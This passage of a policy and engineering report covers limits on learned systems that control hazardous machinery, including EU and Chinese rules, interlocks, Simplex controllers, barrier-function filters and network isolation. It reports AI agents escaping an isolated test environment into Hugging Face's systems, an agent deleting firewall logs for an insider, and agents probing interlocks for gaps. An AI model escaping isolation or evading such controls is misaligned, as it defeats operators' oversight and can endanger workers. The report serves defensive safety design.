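Vermeer and colleagues would also consider banning fully autonomous operations that make, assemble and deliver hazardous materials, if the benefits cannot justify the risk. A firm could technically comply by having someone press a button between two steps, so this rule too would need to specify what that person must check.

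Vermeer and colleagues are doubtful about much broader restrictions. The mobility and dexterity that make a robot useful also make it harmful in the wrong hands, so they think few if any comprehensive restrictions would avoid a serious economic cost. They also note that campaigners for a ban on autonomous weapons have met similar difficulties over agreement and inspection. These doubts apply much more to a ban on general-purpose robots, which would require checks in millions of homes, than to a ban at military command centres, where guards already control entry. Vermeer and colleagues still want governments to act early, while designs are cheap to change, and to set up dedicated institutions comparable to the US Federal Aviation Administration.

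### European law in December 2026

Europe does not ban learning systems from factories, but a new European Union Regulation will limit them when it replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive in January 2027. Controllers with self-evolving behaviour and some autonomy will have to keep a machine within its "defined task and movement space". People must be able to correct the machine at all times, and software that performs a safety function must keep records of its safety decisions for a year.

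This requirement is a capability restriction in the ordinary sense and does not mention machine learning, so it could cover an emulated person who learns on the job. The categories for compulsory outside assessment might not cover her, because she would not be a product of machine learning. However, the manufacturer defines the task and the space, and a definition as broad as "warehouse work" anywhere in the building would restrict a robot very little.

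Updates raise a similar problem. A change counts as a "substantial modification" only if the manufacturer did not foresee or plan it. A manufacturer could therefore sell a robot with a narrow model and plan from the start to replace that model with a general one, and the replacement would not count. But the manufacturer would still have to assess any hazards it can foresee from the machine's intended evolution.

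The AI Act was due to add duties for high-risk systems, including risk management, human oversight and controls on training data. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to a part of the AI Act where most of these duties do not apply directly. The Commission must instead write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it makes under powers from Parliament and the member states.

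| Date | Change in European law |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The Digital Omnibus took effect |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk duties begin for critical infrastructure |
| 2 August 2028 | Deadline for the new AI requirements for machinery to apply |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

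Writing in Social Europe, the European Trade Union Confederation objects that workers will spend two years in a regulatory limbo. But the Omnibus also postponed the high-risk duties for AI in other listed products to August 2028, so the move by itself creates no gap if the Commission meets its deadline. The unions have a stronger argument about content, because nobody yet knows how fully the Commission will carry the duties across. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* similarly concludes that the stated aim is to reorganise the duties, not drop them, but that the result depends on the delegated acts.

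The unions fear that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude a forklift's learned emergency brake, even though the brake could fail to recognise a worker. The present wording probably does cover such a brake, because its purpose is to prevent injury. Coverage is less certain for systems sold only for performance, convenience or automation. The European Union states in the Omnibus's introductory text that these systems do not perform a safety function, but the definition itself also includes any component whose failure endangers people or property. A manufacturer therefore cannot be sure that labelling a crane controller "optimisation software" will keep it outside the definition.

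The same definition matters for critical infrastructure, because the AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or supplies of water, gas, heating or electricity. Chemical plants and ordinary factories are not on that list. The Act might cover a learned pump controller in a waterworks if its failure would endanger somebody, but not otherwise. The owner can find out only by studying the pump and its other safeguards.

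Existing products can also be exempt. If a firm lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties begin, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. A single sale on 1 December 2027 could exempt thousands of later ones. The exemption also gives the firm a reason to delay safety improvements that would require significant design changes.

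### China's rules for agents

China regulates AI agents by the decisions they make and the industries they work in. Its internet regulator, economic planning agency and industry ministry issued joint guidelines on 8 May 2026, according to Xinhua's *China unveils guidelines to regulate, boost innovative development of AI agents* (2026). Geopolitechs' *China's first policy framework for AI agents* provides a full translation. The guidelines call for clear boundaries between decisions reserved for the user, decisions that need the user's authorisation and decisions the agent may take alone, though the user keeps the final say even over those the agent takes alone.

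This approach could work well in a factory. An agent might reorder gloves by itself, ask before changing tomorrow's production and have no power to restart a chlorine line. But the guidelines do not sort particular decisions into the three groups, so a firm could ask for authorisation only once, on the first day, to cover everything.

Under China's guidelines, regulators are to decide where companies may use agents in sensitive sectors, and to apply measures such as filing, testing and product recalls. Office and entertainment agents get lighter treatment, based largely on self-assessment. The guidelines also promote uses that the strong form of the restriction would ban. They encourage companies to connect agents to machine tools, industrial robots and production lines, and to develop agents for dispatching electricity and robots for handling hazardous materials. China's wider AI programme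 aims for agents and similar applications to reach more than 70% adoption by 2027. CSET's *Implementation Opinions* (2026) translates a separate Chinese policy on AI in manufacturing, which has similar ambitions for factories.

Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* describes the May document as rules that require developers to detect and block improper behaviour. The translation reads more like a programme of work for ministries and industry, with no effective date or schedule of penalties. Geopolitechs adds that many Chinese experts consider catastrophic scenarios overstated because people can limit an agent's computing, credit and permissions. That argument supports capability restrictions, since it holds only if somebody imposes the limits.

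Binding requirements may follow in China. MLex's *China advances AI-agent governance with draft security guide, mandatory standard* (2026) reported in July that authorities had approved a project to develop a compulsory standard for agents, and drafting had begun by September. China has also published a seven-part set of standards on how agents identify themselves, work together and use tools. Officials plan to make the identity codes compulsory after pilot tests, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026).

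Concern about loss of control is growing in China too. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) reports that the government issued version 3.0 of its AI safety framework on 14 September. According to Outlook India, the framework recognises that advanced AI might acquire resources, copy itself and seek power. But it only states principles and does not license any particular machine.

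### American bills and nuclear weapons

The strictest American proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, covers systems according to their capability. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems that show certain warning traits, and pause advanced AI development. It had not become law by early December. In Britain, the MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill the same month to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Both bills target what developers build, so a plant owner with an ordinary learned valve controller would probably be unaffected.

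Governments have come closest to an absolute limit on AI's reach with nuclear weapons, where the danger is extreme and the forbidden decision is easy to name. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use them, but this was a political commitment without inspections. The American defence authorisation act for 2025 made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's decision on using nuclear weapons.

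Congress did not pass an earlier bill that would have gone further. The Block Nuclear Launch by Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Act, introduced in 2023, would have denied federal money for any launch by an autonomous system without meaningful human control.

The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, while the United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep humans involved in all actions critical to informing that decision and carrying it out. Under the narrower promise, a president could make the final choice in a few minutes based on an attack warning that only a machine had checked. A plant manager who approves an AI agent's request to open a valve is in a similar position if the agent also supplies the only pressure reading. A rule that reserves a decision for a person should therefore also give that person an independent source of information.

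### Eight cases

The table applies the four triggers to eight machines. The last column is a suggestion and does not describe current law.

| Case | Learns or emulates a brain | Broadly capable | Dangerous machine | Sensitive place | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot vacuum in a flat | Yes | No | No | No | Ordinary product law |
| Learned cooling controller in a data centre | Yes | No | Slightly | Sometimes | Fixed temperature limits |
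| Language model that schedules a factory | Yes | Yes | Through other machines | Sometimes | Orders from an approved list |
| Forklift with a learned emergency brake | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Outside assessment of the brake |
| Hand-programmed valve on a chlorine tank | No | No | Yes | Yes | Separate interlock |
| Toy robot with a model of a worm's nervous system | Yes | No | No | No | Ordinary product law |
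| Warehouse humanoid with a general model | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Narrow task, set area, approval for new functions |
| Emulated human operator at a chemical plant | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No control of hazardous equipment |

A rule based only on how the system is built would cover seven of the eight, including the vacuum and the toy, but miss the chlorine valve. One based only on capability would leave out the forklift, although its brake may be all that protects a worker who steps out from behind a shelf. A rule based only on danger gives the most sensible result, if it also counts the danger from machines the system commands. Otherwise, it would treat the scheduler as harmless.

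Location matters mostly for the milder cases. The vacuum needs no special rule in a flat but should stay out of a military command centre. If the cooling controller fails, an ordinary data centre may lose some servers, but a failure at one that handles emergency calls could endanger lives.

The humanoid is the hardest case under European law. If a separate conventional system detects people and stops the robot, the robot's general model might not perform a safety function, and the robot could avoid compulsory outside assessment. The limit on the robot's task and movement space might still apply, but only if a trained model counts as self-evolving, which a firm could dispute if its model is frozen.

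For the emulated operator, the ban should cover the plant's controls but leave her other connections alone.

A drafter could therefore start with danger, adjust for location, use capability to decide how strict the conditions should be, and consider how the system is built mainly when choosing the tests. One possible rule would pass Brooks's test of naming who must do what:

*A site owner must not let a trained or brain-emulating system change the operation of equipment that could kill or seriously injure someone, directly or through another machine, unless an independent assessor has approved the task, the area and the version of the system.*

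The words "change the operation" would cover recommendations that a machine accepts automatically, and "trained" would cover frozen models and tables copied from them. The chlorine valve would stay under ordinary plant safety rules. The phrase "could kill or seriously injure" is still too broad because it would include a falling box, so the regulator would have to add thresholds for weight, speed, pressure and toxic material. A system that can do far more than its approved task should have to meet an extra condition, such as having its unneeded functions removed.

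## Limits built into machines and their controllers

An assessor can approve a task and an area, but the machine needs built-in limits to hold the system to them. These limits are most reliable when they work the same way whichever computer sends the command. Du, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities*, draw on experience with language-model agents at the Advanced Photon Source, a large X-ray facility near Chicago. They treat an agent as a fallible operator, never as a safety controller, and they don't count instructions in its prompt as a safety boundary, because the model may misread them. They want limits on travel, speed and exposure in the equipment's own control layer wherever possible, so that layer can reject any request outside the operating envelope before it reaches the hardware.

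### Mechanical limits

The simplest limit is a part too weak or too short to do harm. A steel end stop keeps a sliding axis from passing a certain point, and a narrow orifice in a pipe caps the flow however far the valve opens. Software cannot change either. Vermeer and colleagues suggest limiting the grip strength and range of motion of robots that lift elderly people, so that they cannot pinch anyone.

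Joint motors and end stops need careful sizing. A joint motor with a maximum torque of 60 newton-metres can push with up to 50 newtons at the end of a 1.2-metre arm, roughly the weight of five litres of water. If the arm folds to 0.3 metres, the same motor can push with up to 200 newtons. An end stop has to absorb the energy of whatever hits it, which grows with the square of the speed. A 50-kilogram carriage has 25 joules of kinetic energy at one metre per second and 100 joules at two. A stop that was strong enough for the old controller may therefore break if a learned controller moves the machine faster.

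Mechanical limits restrict a robot even when nobody is in danger. An arm too weak to crush a hand also cannot lift an engine block. A weak motor also doesn't prevent the arm from dropping its load. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions of ISO 10218, the main international safety standard for industrial robots. The 2025 edition adds a requirement to keep the arm in a safe position when the power fails.

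### Interlocks

An interlock acts only in a dangerous situation, so the machine keeps its full strength the rest of the time. In the factory cell, while the gate is shut, a current through the gate switch keeps a heavy relay closed, and the relay feeds the motors. Opening the gate interrupts the current, so a spring opens the relay and the motors lose power. A cut wire also stops the machine, as do most other faults. The main exception is a relay whose contacts have welded together, so designers put two relays in series and have both checked after every stop to confirm that they opened.

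Other interlocks block dangerous combinations. In a chemical plant, an interlock might keep a reactor's feed valve shut unless the stirrer is turning and the cooling water is flowing.

An interlock can easily lose its separation from the controller. If a pressure interlock closes the same feed valve that the learned controller adjusts, neither can stop the flow when that valve jams open. The interlock needs its own valve and, for the same reason, its own pressure sensor.

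Staff can also defeat an interlock. Every trip interrupts production, so somebody may tape the switch down to keep the line moving. A learned controller may well run close to the limit, where output is highest, causing more trips and giving staff more reason to bypass the interlock. The owner should count the trips and treat a rise as a fault in the controller.

### Independent safety controllers

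A cell with several robots and a dozen gates needs more logic than a few relays can provide, so engineers add a safety controller, a small computer that runs only the safety logic and constantly tests itself. It can stop the robots but does not plan their work.

Such equipment can be very reliable. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues of Siemens (2026) cite the company's figures for a chain from an emergency-stop button through a safety controller to two relays that cut the power. The calculated rate of dangerous failure is about one in 136 million hours. The controller and its input and output modules account for about two thirds of it.

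A safety controller can also enforce a boundary that exists only in software. It reads the joint positions and cuts the power if the arm leaves the permitted space, while a learning system can choose any path inside. If an arm moves at one metre per second, the controller takes 0.15 seconds to react and the brakes slow the arm by 2.5 metres per second every second, the arm travels 35 centimetres after crossing the boundary. The boundary must therefore be at least that far from the wall it protects.

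According to Hartmann and colleagues, the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 covers boundaries that change while the robot works. It also requires a checksum, a short number computed from the safety settings that lets an inspector notice if they have changed. The protection still depends on who is allowed to change the controller's software.

### The Simplex design

Abruptly stopping a process that runs day and night may waste a batch or create a new hazard. The Simplex design instead keeps the process running under a different controller. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first used it to test new controllers on dangerous equipment and to update software while the equipment was running. It has three parts: a complex controller that performs well but that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers trust, and a monitor that switches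 control between them.

The monitor has to switch to the simple controller while that controller can still recover. Suppose a learned controller fills a tank that overflows at 100%, and at full flow the level rises by half a percentage point a second. The simple controller can only close the feed valve, which takes 20 seconds. The flow falls steadily as the valve closes, so the level rises another five points. If the monitor checks the level once a second, the level may also rise half a point between checks, so the threshold for switching has to be 94.5% or lower. Control can return to the learned controller once the level is well below the threshold, say at 85%, so that the two controllers do not keep alternating.

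The calculation depends on accurate information about the valve. If dirt slows the valve and it takes 40 seconds to close, the level rises ten points and the tank overflows, even though the monitor switched at the right moment.

Simplex suits learning systems because engineers have to verify only the monitor and the simple controller. *ADMITBench* (2026) describes a version called Black-Box Simplex for controllers whose internal workings are unavailable, which would matter to a plant owner who rents a model from an AI company. The simple controller should also differ in design from the complex one. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) describes ordinary redundancy as vulnerable to design faults that learned components share. For example, three copies of one neural network could all misread the same reflection, so a majority vote would not catch the error.

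Falling back on the simple controller reduces performance. Engineers can prove recovery only from a certain range of conditions, so the monitor has to intervene at the edge of that range even if the learned controller was doing well. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this loss for mobile robots by choosing among several trusted controllers according to the conditions. Their design stayed safe when they deliberately introduced faults, and it protected a robot whose main controller had learned by imitation.

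Some machines have no good simple controller. A simple program can close a valve, but nobody has a short, provable program for a humanoid robot that is halfway down a staircase carrying a tray of glasses.

### Filters that correct commands

A safety filter leaves the learning system in charge and changes individual commands. Engineers begin with a safety margin h(x), where x stands for the machine's current state, such as its position and speed. The margin is positive when the machine is safe and zero at the edge of danger. The filter allows only commands for which

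dh/dt ≥ −a·h

Here dh/dt is the rate at which the margin changes, and a is a positive number that the engineers choose. The condition allows the margin to shrink quickly when it is large, only slowly as it approaches zero, and not at all at zero. *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) sets out the theory behind this condition.

For example, suppose a cart is 0.3 metres from a wall and a = 2 per second. The margin h is the distance to the wall, which shrinks at the cart's speed v, so dh/dt = −v. The condition becomes −v ≥ −2 × 0.3, which limits the speed to 0.6 metres per second. At 0.1 metres, the limit is 0.2 metres per second. If the cart always moves as fast as the filter allows, its distance from the wall after t seconds is 0.3 × e^(−2t) metres. That is about 4 centimetres after one second and half a centimetre after two, and it never reaches zero.

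The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the learning system proposed, as *State-action control barrier functions* (2023) describes. If u₀ is the proposed command, the filter finds the u that minimises (u − u₀)² while meeting the condition. At 0.3 metres from the wall, it reduces a requested approach speed of one metre per second to 0.6, but leaves a request for 0.4, or for any speed away from the wall, unchanged.

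This simple version assumes the cart can change speed at once. To follow the falling cap from 0.6 metres per second, the cart has to slow at a rate of a × v, or 1.2 metres per second every second. If its brakes can slow it by only 0.5 metres per second every second, it needs 36 centimetres to stop and hits the wall. A margin that includes the braking distance fixes this: h = d − v²/(2b), where d is the distance to the wall and b is the braking rate. With b = 0.5, that margin is already zero at 0.55 metres per second at the same distance, so the filter has to start slowing the cart earlier.

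The calculation also has to run often, because a cart moving at 0.6 metres per second covers the whole 0.3 metres within half a second of a check.

With a = 5, the cart could approach at 1.5 metres per second, but it would need brakes more than six times as strong as with a = 2. A low value allows weaker brakes but makes the cart crawl long before it reaches the wall.

In *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026) used a filter to keep a robot arm away from a person. In 15,000 seconds of simulation, a conventional speed limit let the arm complete 41 laps of its task. A filter that could also steer the arm aside allowed 994, but the arm strayed so far from its path that it might have hit nearby equipment. A second version slowed the arm along its planned path and reduced the average path error by 63%. If no permitted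 command existed, the arm braked as hard as it could. Part of the advantage comes from measuring the person's acceleration, so it depends on sensors that can do this reliably.

Jäger and colleagues note that filters can cause chattering, in which commands flip rapidly back and forth, and this could wear out a valve. A filter's guarantee depends on an accurate model of the machine. Wabersich and Zeilinger warn in *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021) that even minor deviations can make a filter fail, and they propose a recovery method that brings the machine back towards safe conditions.

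### Separation distance near a person

For a robot that works near people without a fence, the most important margin is the distance to the nearest person. ISO (2025) brought the calculation into the main standard, ISO 10218-2, as a compulsory annex. It had previously been in a separate technical specification. The robot must be far enough away to stop before a person walking towards it could reach it:

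S = v_h × (T_r + T_s) + v_r × T_r + B + C

The person walks at speed v_h, usually 1.6 metres per second. T_r is the time the system takes to react, and T_s is the time the robot takes to brake. The robot moves at speed v_r until it starts to brake, then travels a further distance B. C allows for measurement errors and for a person's arm reaching past the sensor before the sensor detects it.

The table uses the values from Parma's experiment: a reaction time of 0.15 seconds, braking at 2.5 metres per second squared and an allowance of 0.25 metres. All distances are in metres.

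| Robot speed (m/s) | Person's walk | Robot before braking | Robot while braking | Allowance | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.94 |
| 1.0 | 0.88 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 1.48 |
| 2.0 | 1.52 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 2.87 |

The distance the person walks is the largest part of the required separation at every robot speed, so a quick reaction shortens the separation a great deal. When the robot moves at one metre per second, every extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. A safety controller can also use the formula to calculate a speed limit from the person's distance. If somebody stands 1.2 metres away, the robot may move at up to 0.75 metres per second. If they are within about half a metre, it has to stand still.

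The result depends heavily on the assumed walking speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumed 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small. Using that speed in the example above would cut the separation at one metre per second from 1.48 to 1.04 metres, which would be too short for anyone who hurried.

Longer distances are not always better for production. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026) point out that a large zone lets the robot move fast but stops it whenever somebody walks past. They filmed two working cells over several shifts and used a learned vision system to propose better zones. In one cell the distance fell from 1.744 to 1.435 metres, and output rose by 9% on average across the two cells. Because the vision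 system had no connection to the robot's safety equipment and a safety engineer reviewed its proposals, they conclude that its errors could not make the cell less safe. This holds as long as the engineer checks each proposal against the formula.

ISO 10218-2 does not cover consumer robots, service robots in places open to the public, or the hazards created when a mobile platform carrying a robot arm moves around. The Slovak edition, ÚNMS SR's *STN EN ISO 10218-2* (2025), keeps the previous version alongside the new one until 31 March 2027, so a contract should name the version it relies on.

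### Integrity levels and the number of demands

A drafter also has to decide how reliable an interlock must be. The safety integrity levels (SILs) in IEC 61508 are based on how often a safety function may fail dangerously. The standard uses one scale for functions that are rarely needed and another for those needed often.

| Level | Rare demands: dangerous failures | Frequent or continuous demands: dangerous failures |
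|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 demands | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million hours |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 demands | 1 in 1 million to 1 in 10 million hours |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million hours |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 demands | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 1 billion hours |

A demand is an occasion when the safety function has to act. Pepperl+Fuchs, an industrial sensor maker, puts the dividing line between the two scales at one demand a year. Under the 2025 robot standard, most industrial robots need SIL 2 safety functions or an equivalent. SIL 1 is enough for a robot whose arm weighs at most 10 kilograms, moves no faster than 250 millimetres per second and pushes with no more than 50 newtons.

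If an interlock fails once in 1,000 demands and the plant needs it once a year, it will fail to prevent an accident about once in 1,000 years. If a learned controller pushes the process to the limit ten times a day, the interlock will face 3,650 demands a year and fail between three and four times, or about once every 100 days. To get back to one failure in 1,000 years, the interlock could fail only once in 3.65 million demands, which is far beyond SIL 4.

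This multiplication assumes that every demand has its own one-in-1,000 chance of failure, as it might if a sensor misses certain flow patterns. Other interlocks fail because a part breaks and nobody notices until the next test or demand. With yearly tests, such a fault stays hidden for six months on average, so a one-in-1,000 chance means that the part breaks about once in 500 years. At ten demands a day, almost every breakage would lead to an accident within hours, which is why the frequent-demand scale counts failures per hour. The result would be about one accident in 500 years instead of one every 100 days, although a relay meant for a few trips a year would probably wear out sooner.

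The cost comparison for the chemical plant assumed only one potentially disastrous command in 50 years. An owner can keep demands on the interlock rare by putting a filter or an ordinary speed limit in front of it, so that it acts only when the first limit has failed. The permit could also require the owner to disconnect the learned controller after, say, the interlock's second trip in a year.

A second interlock of the same design, like a second copy of an emulated operator, adds less protection than it seems to. Engineers often assume that about 10% of failures affect both copies, for example because of a shared fault in manufacture or maintenance. If each interlock fails once in 1,000 demands, both then fail together about once in 10,000 demands, rather than the once in a million expected if their failures were independent. The pair is therefore only about ten times as reliable as a single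 interlock. *GURU* (2026) reports that in nuclear plants, the main concern of this kind is software faults common to every identical copy, and that the established defence is to use different designs.

itemis, a software company, notes that the figures in the table cover only random hardware failures, and that probabilities are of little use for mistakes in a specification or program. IEC 61508 deals with those mistakes through rules for how engineers develop the system. The same caution applies to an AI agent that looks for a gap in an interlock. Its demands are not random, so a failure rate of one in 1,000 is no guide to its chance of success.

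### Emergency stops and safe states

A protective stop happens automatically, for instance when somebody walks through a light beam. An emergency stop usually depends on a person noticing the danger and pressing a button, so safety standards treat it as a supplement to other protection. After either one, the machine should stay stopped until a person has checked the area and reset it, and the learning system should have no way to reset it.

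Stops also differ in whether and when they cut the power to the motors. A category 0 stop cuts it immediately. A category 1 stop first uses the motors to brake the machine, which may bring a fast arm to rest sooner, and then cuts the power. A category 2 stop leaves the power on after the machine has stopped. The right choice depends on the machine's safe state, the condition in which it can do the least harm.

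| Machine | If someone cuts all power | Safer state |
|---|---|---|
| Conveyor | The belt stops | Power off |
| Hoist | The load falls unless a brake holds it | Spring brake on |
| Reactor with a heat-producing reaction | The contents may keep heating | Feed shut, cooling on |
| Walking humanoid | It falls over | Standing still, in balance |
| Flying drone | It drops | On the ground at a clear site |

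Anyone who orders the stop, whether a worker or a regulator with the legal power to do so, needs a button that leads to the state in the last column.

Ding and colleagues put a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in a cell of 3 by 1.5 metres, with a light curtain and a safety controller. The controller could order the robot to halt but could not cut its power, because a robot that lost power in mid-stride would fall. Even when ordered to halt, the robot may have to put its foot down first. Stopping took between 0.3 and 1 second, and the full sequence, from the interruption of the light beam to standstill, took up to about 1.1 seconds. A person walks 1.76 metres in that time, more than the depth of the cell.

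They also interrupted the communications 12 times, and each time the robot came to a balanced halt within 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 trials cannot rule out a fall in one stop out of five. A bigger problem is that the halt depends on the robot's own balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer with no safety rating. Two relays can override a fixed arm's software, but a humanoid needs the software that might be faulty to carry out the safe stop. Ding and colleagues therefore do not claim that the whole system meets a certified safety level. Until somebody solves this problem, an owner can keep people far enough away that the robot could not fall on them.

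A drone is worse off, because hovering uses up its battery. If it loses power at 50 metres, it hits the ground about three seconds later at roughly 110 kilometres an hour. Vermeer and colleagues would have a malfunctioning robot avoid people first and critical infrastructure second, ahead of reaching a safe place to wait. A drone with nowhere to land would need somewhere to crash without killing anyone.

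This only works if the drone can still reach a landing site. Suppose the nearest one is 3 kilometres away and the drone flies at 10 metres per second. The flight takes five minutes and the descent perhaps one more. The flight controller should reject any command that would leave less than six minutes of battery plus a reserve for wind. As with the tank, the limit has to take effect while the drone can still get to safety.

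### Bad data, missing hazards and actions that add up

Any limit that relies on a sensor can fail if the sensor is wrong. Suppose the cart's sensor overstates the distance to the wall by 10 centimetres. When the cart reaches the wall, the filter still calculates a margin of 10 centimetres and allows a speed of 0.2 metres per second, so the cart hits the wall even though every command was within the limit.

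*Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) gives a similar example. A knock shifts the camera on a mobile robot, so an obstacle seems farther from the robot's path than it is. The planner chooses a route too close to the obstacle, and the collision monitor, which uses the same camera, approves it. A second camera would help only if the knock did not move it too, so a separate proximity sensor may be better.

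Wear can cause the same problem without any visible fault. If the brakes in the separation example lose half their strength, the robot needs 2.32 metres at one metre per second, but the safety controller still enforces 1.48 metres. The limit therefore depends on regular brake tests, and the permit should specify how often to do them.

A limit also covers only the hazards someone thought of. The separation formula protects people from the robot's arm, but a metre-long pipe in the robot's grip extends the danger zone by a metre. Preventing harm that takes hardly any force, such as misplacing the *Salmonella* culture, requires a rule about where the robot may put what it is holding and a reliable way to identify the object.

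The hardest case is a combination of actions that are each permitted. A controller that accepts up to five litres of acid per command will accept 40 such commands in a row, and 200 litres may overheat the tank. A laboratory robot may be permitted to pour both bleach and acid, but the two together release chlorine gas. Ten 250-kilogram robots may each be allowed onto a platform that holds only two tonnes, and no limit inside a single robot would detect the overload if all ten were on it at once.

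*Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) observes that most safety filters for vehicles check whether a command would cause an immediate problem, such as a collision, but not whether the vehicle could still complete its journey. For example, a drone can pass every collision check on its way out and then have too little battery to return.

Limits that keep a record can stop some of these sequences. An engineer could cap the total acid per hour, block the acid pump while the tank contains bleach, and have a shared controller count the robots on the platform. Engineers could also run a learning system in a simulator to search for harmful sequences, then add a limit for each one it finds. This search works well for a controller with two valves, but a general-purpose robot has too many possible sequences for anyone to check, which is another reason to remove the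 functions its task does not need.

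## Limits on connections, permissions and command over other machines

Limits built into a machine apply to every command it receives. An owner can also control which commands reach it, by connecting a learning system only to the machines it needs for its work and restricting which commands it may send them.

### Separate networks and one-way links

A computer can command a machine only if a chain of connections joins them. Suppose a learning system runs the ovens in a factory's paint shop, and the factory also has a boiler house. If both areas share one network, a stolen password or a wrong address in the paint shop may affect the boiler. The owner can instead give each area its own network and join the networks through a gateway, a computer that passes only listed types of message between listed senders and receivers. The learning system can then reach the ovens but not the boiler.

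Many learning systems don't need to send anything into the plant. A model that predicts when a pump will wear out needs vibration readings but not control of the pump. CISA recommends pushing such data out of the plant's network without giving the AI system standing access to that network. It also recommends one-way transfer where data has to cross to the business network.

The strictest kind of one-way link is a data diode, which has a transmitter at the plant end and only a receiver at the office end, so no software in the office can send a command through the link. The plant's computer also can't tell whether its data arrived, so engineers number the messages and have the receiving computer look for gaps.

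Staff can easily rebuild the return path by accident. If an operator copies every recommendation from an office screen into the pump's controller, the model is controlling the pump with a delay of a minute or two. A supplier's remote maintenance connection may also provide a return path. According to CISA, some industrial devices now have built-in AI that may need the internet, and owners should ask whether the device can work on site without an internet connection.

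Some plants are hard to divide into parts that can be connected to an agent separately. At the Advanced Photon Source, the X-ray facility near Chicago, engineers can connect an agent to only one experimental station because each station has its own instruments. But the accelerator that supplies every station has a single control system with a few million channels, each carrying a reading or a setting. Du and colleagues report that agents there mostly read data. Where agents may also change settings, the software checks each request against a list of permitted channels and a limit for each channel.

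One recommendation for instruments in general is a dedicated gateway that is read-only by default and accepts changes only on the channels a job requires. Because the gateway sits between the agent's computer and the control system, an agent can't remove the restriction by rewriting its own code. This protection is lost if the agent's computer has any other connection to the equipment.

### The July 2026 incident

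Isolation can fail even at a company with a large security staff. In July 2026, OpenAI agents got past the controls of a supposedly isolated test environment and reached outside systems, including those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents* (Avcioglu, 2026) reports that the agents were active in Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July and that OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July.

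The incident is a poor guide to how often an ordinary factory agent would escape, because OpenAI was measuring hacking skill, had turned off some safeguards for the test, and was using an unreleased research model. But a town waterworks has far fewer security engineers than OpenAI and often much older equipment.

OpenAI concluded that the controls that prevent, detect and limit an intrusion must be independent of one another. A plant owner should therefore plan for the network boundary to fail. If an agent from the paint shop reaches the controller of a chlorine valve, the controller should reject commands from the unknown sender. If it accepts them, a separate interlock should still protect the tank. The owner also needs to learn of the intrusion within minutes. This is easier in a plant than in an office, because the same few devices exchange the same kinds of message every day and a new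 connection stands out.

### An identity for each agent

A gateway or controller can apply different rules to different agents only if it can tell them apart. If five agents share one password, the records cannot show which of them opened a valve, and the owner has to shut out all five if someone steals it. CISA wants logs to identify an AI system separately from any person or ordinary machine. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with five agencies from the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, warns that attackers can steal keys that never change or that several agents share. An attacker with a trusted agent's key can give orders in that agent's name, and the logs will look normal.

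Separate identities do not prevent a problem that security engineers call the confused deputy, in which someone with few permissions gets a more privileged system to act for them. In one of the guidance's examples, a company lets an agent install security updates and gives it broad access to files. An insider asks it to install a patch and clean up the firewall's logs. The insider is not allowed to delete those logs, but the agent is, so it deletes them.

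*Decentralized Granular Access Control for Agentic AI Systems in Critical Infrastructure* (Malik, Jayasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence that Microsoft uses for agents that help run its cloud data centre networks. Each request identifies the agent and the person it is working for, and gives details of the job. The system allows an action only if the person, the agent and the job all permit it. In a factory, a technician might have the right to change oven temperatures and restart a conveyor, while the agent's role covers temperatures only. The agent could then change a temperature for the technician but could not restart the conveyor. It could change nothing for a visitor who had no right to make changes.

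This arrangement needs a person to be logged in, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge is awkward when something breaks at night. If an owner left a manager's account logged in permanently to avoid this, the defence would be gone, because every night-time request would carry the manager's full permissions.

### Permission for values as well as names

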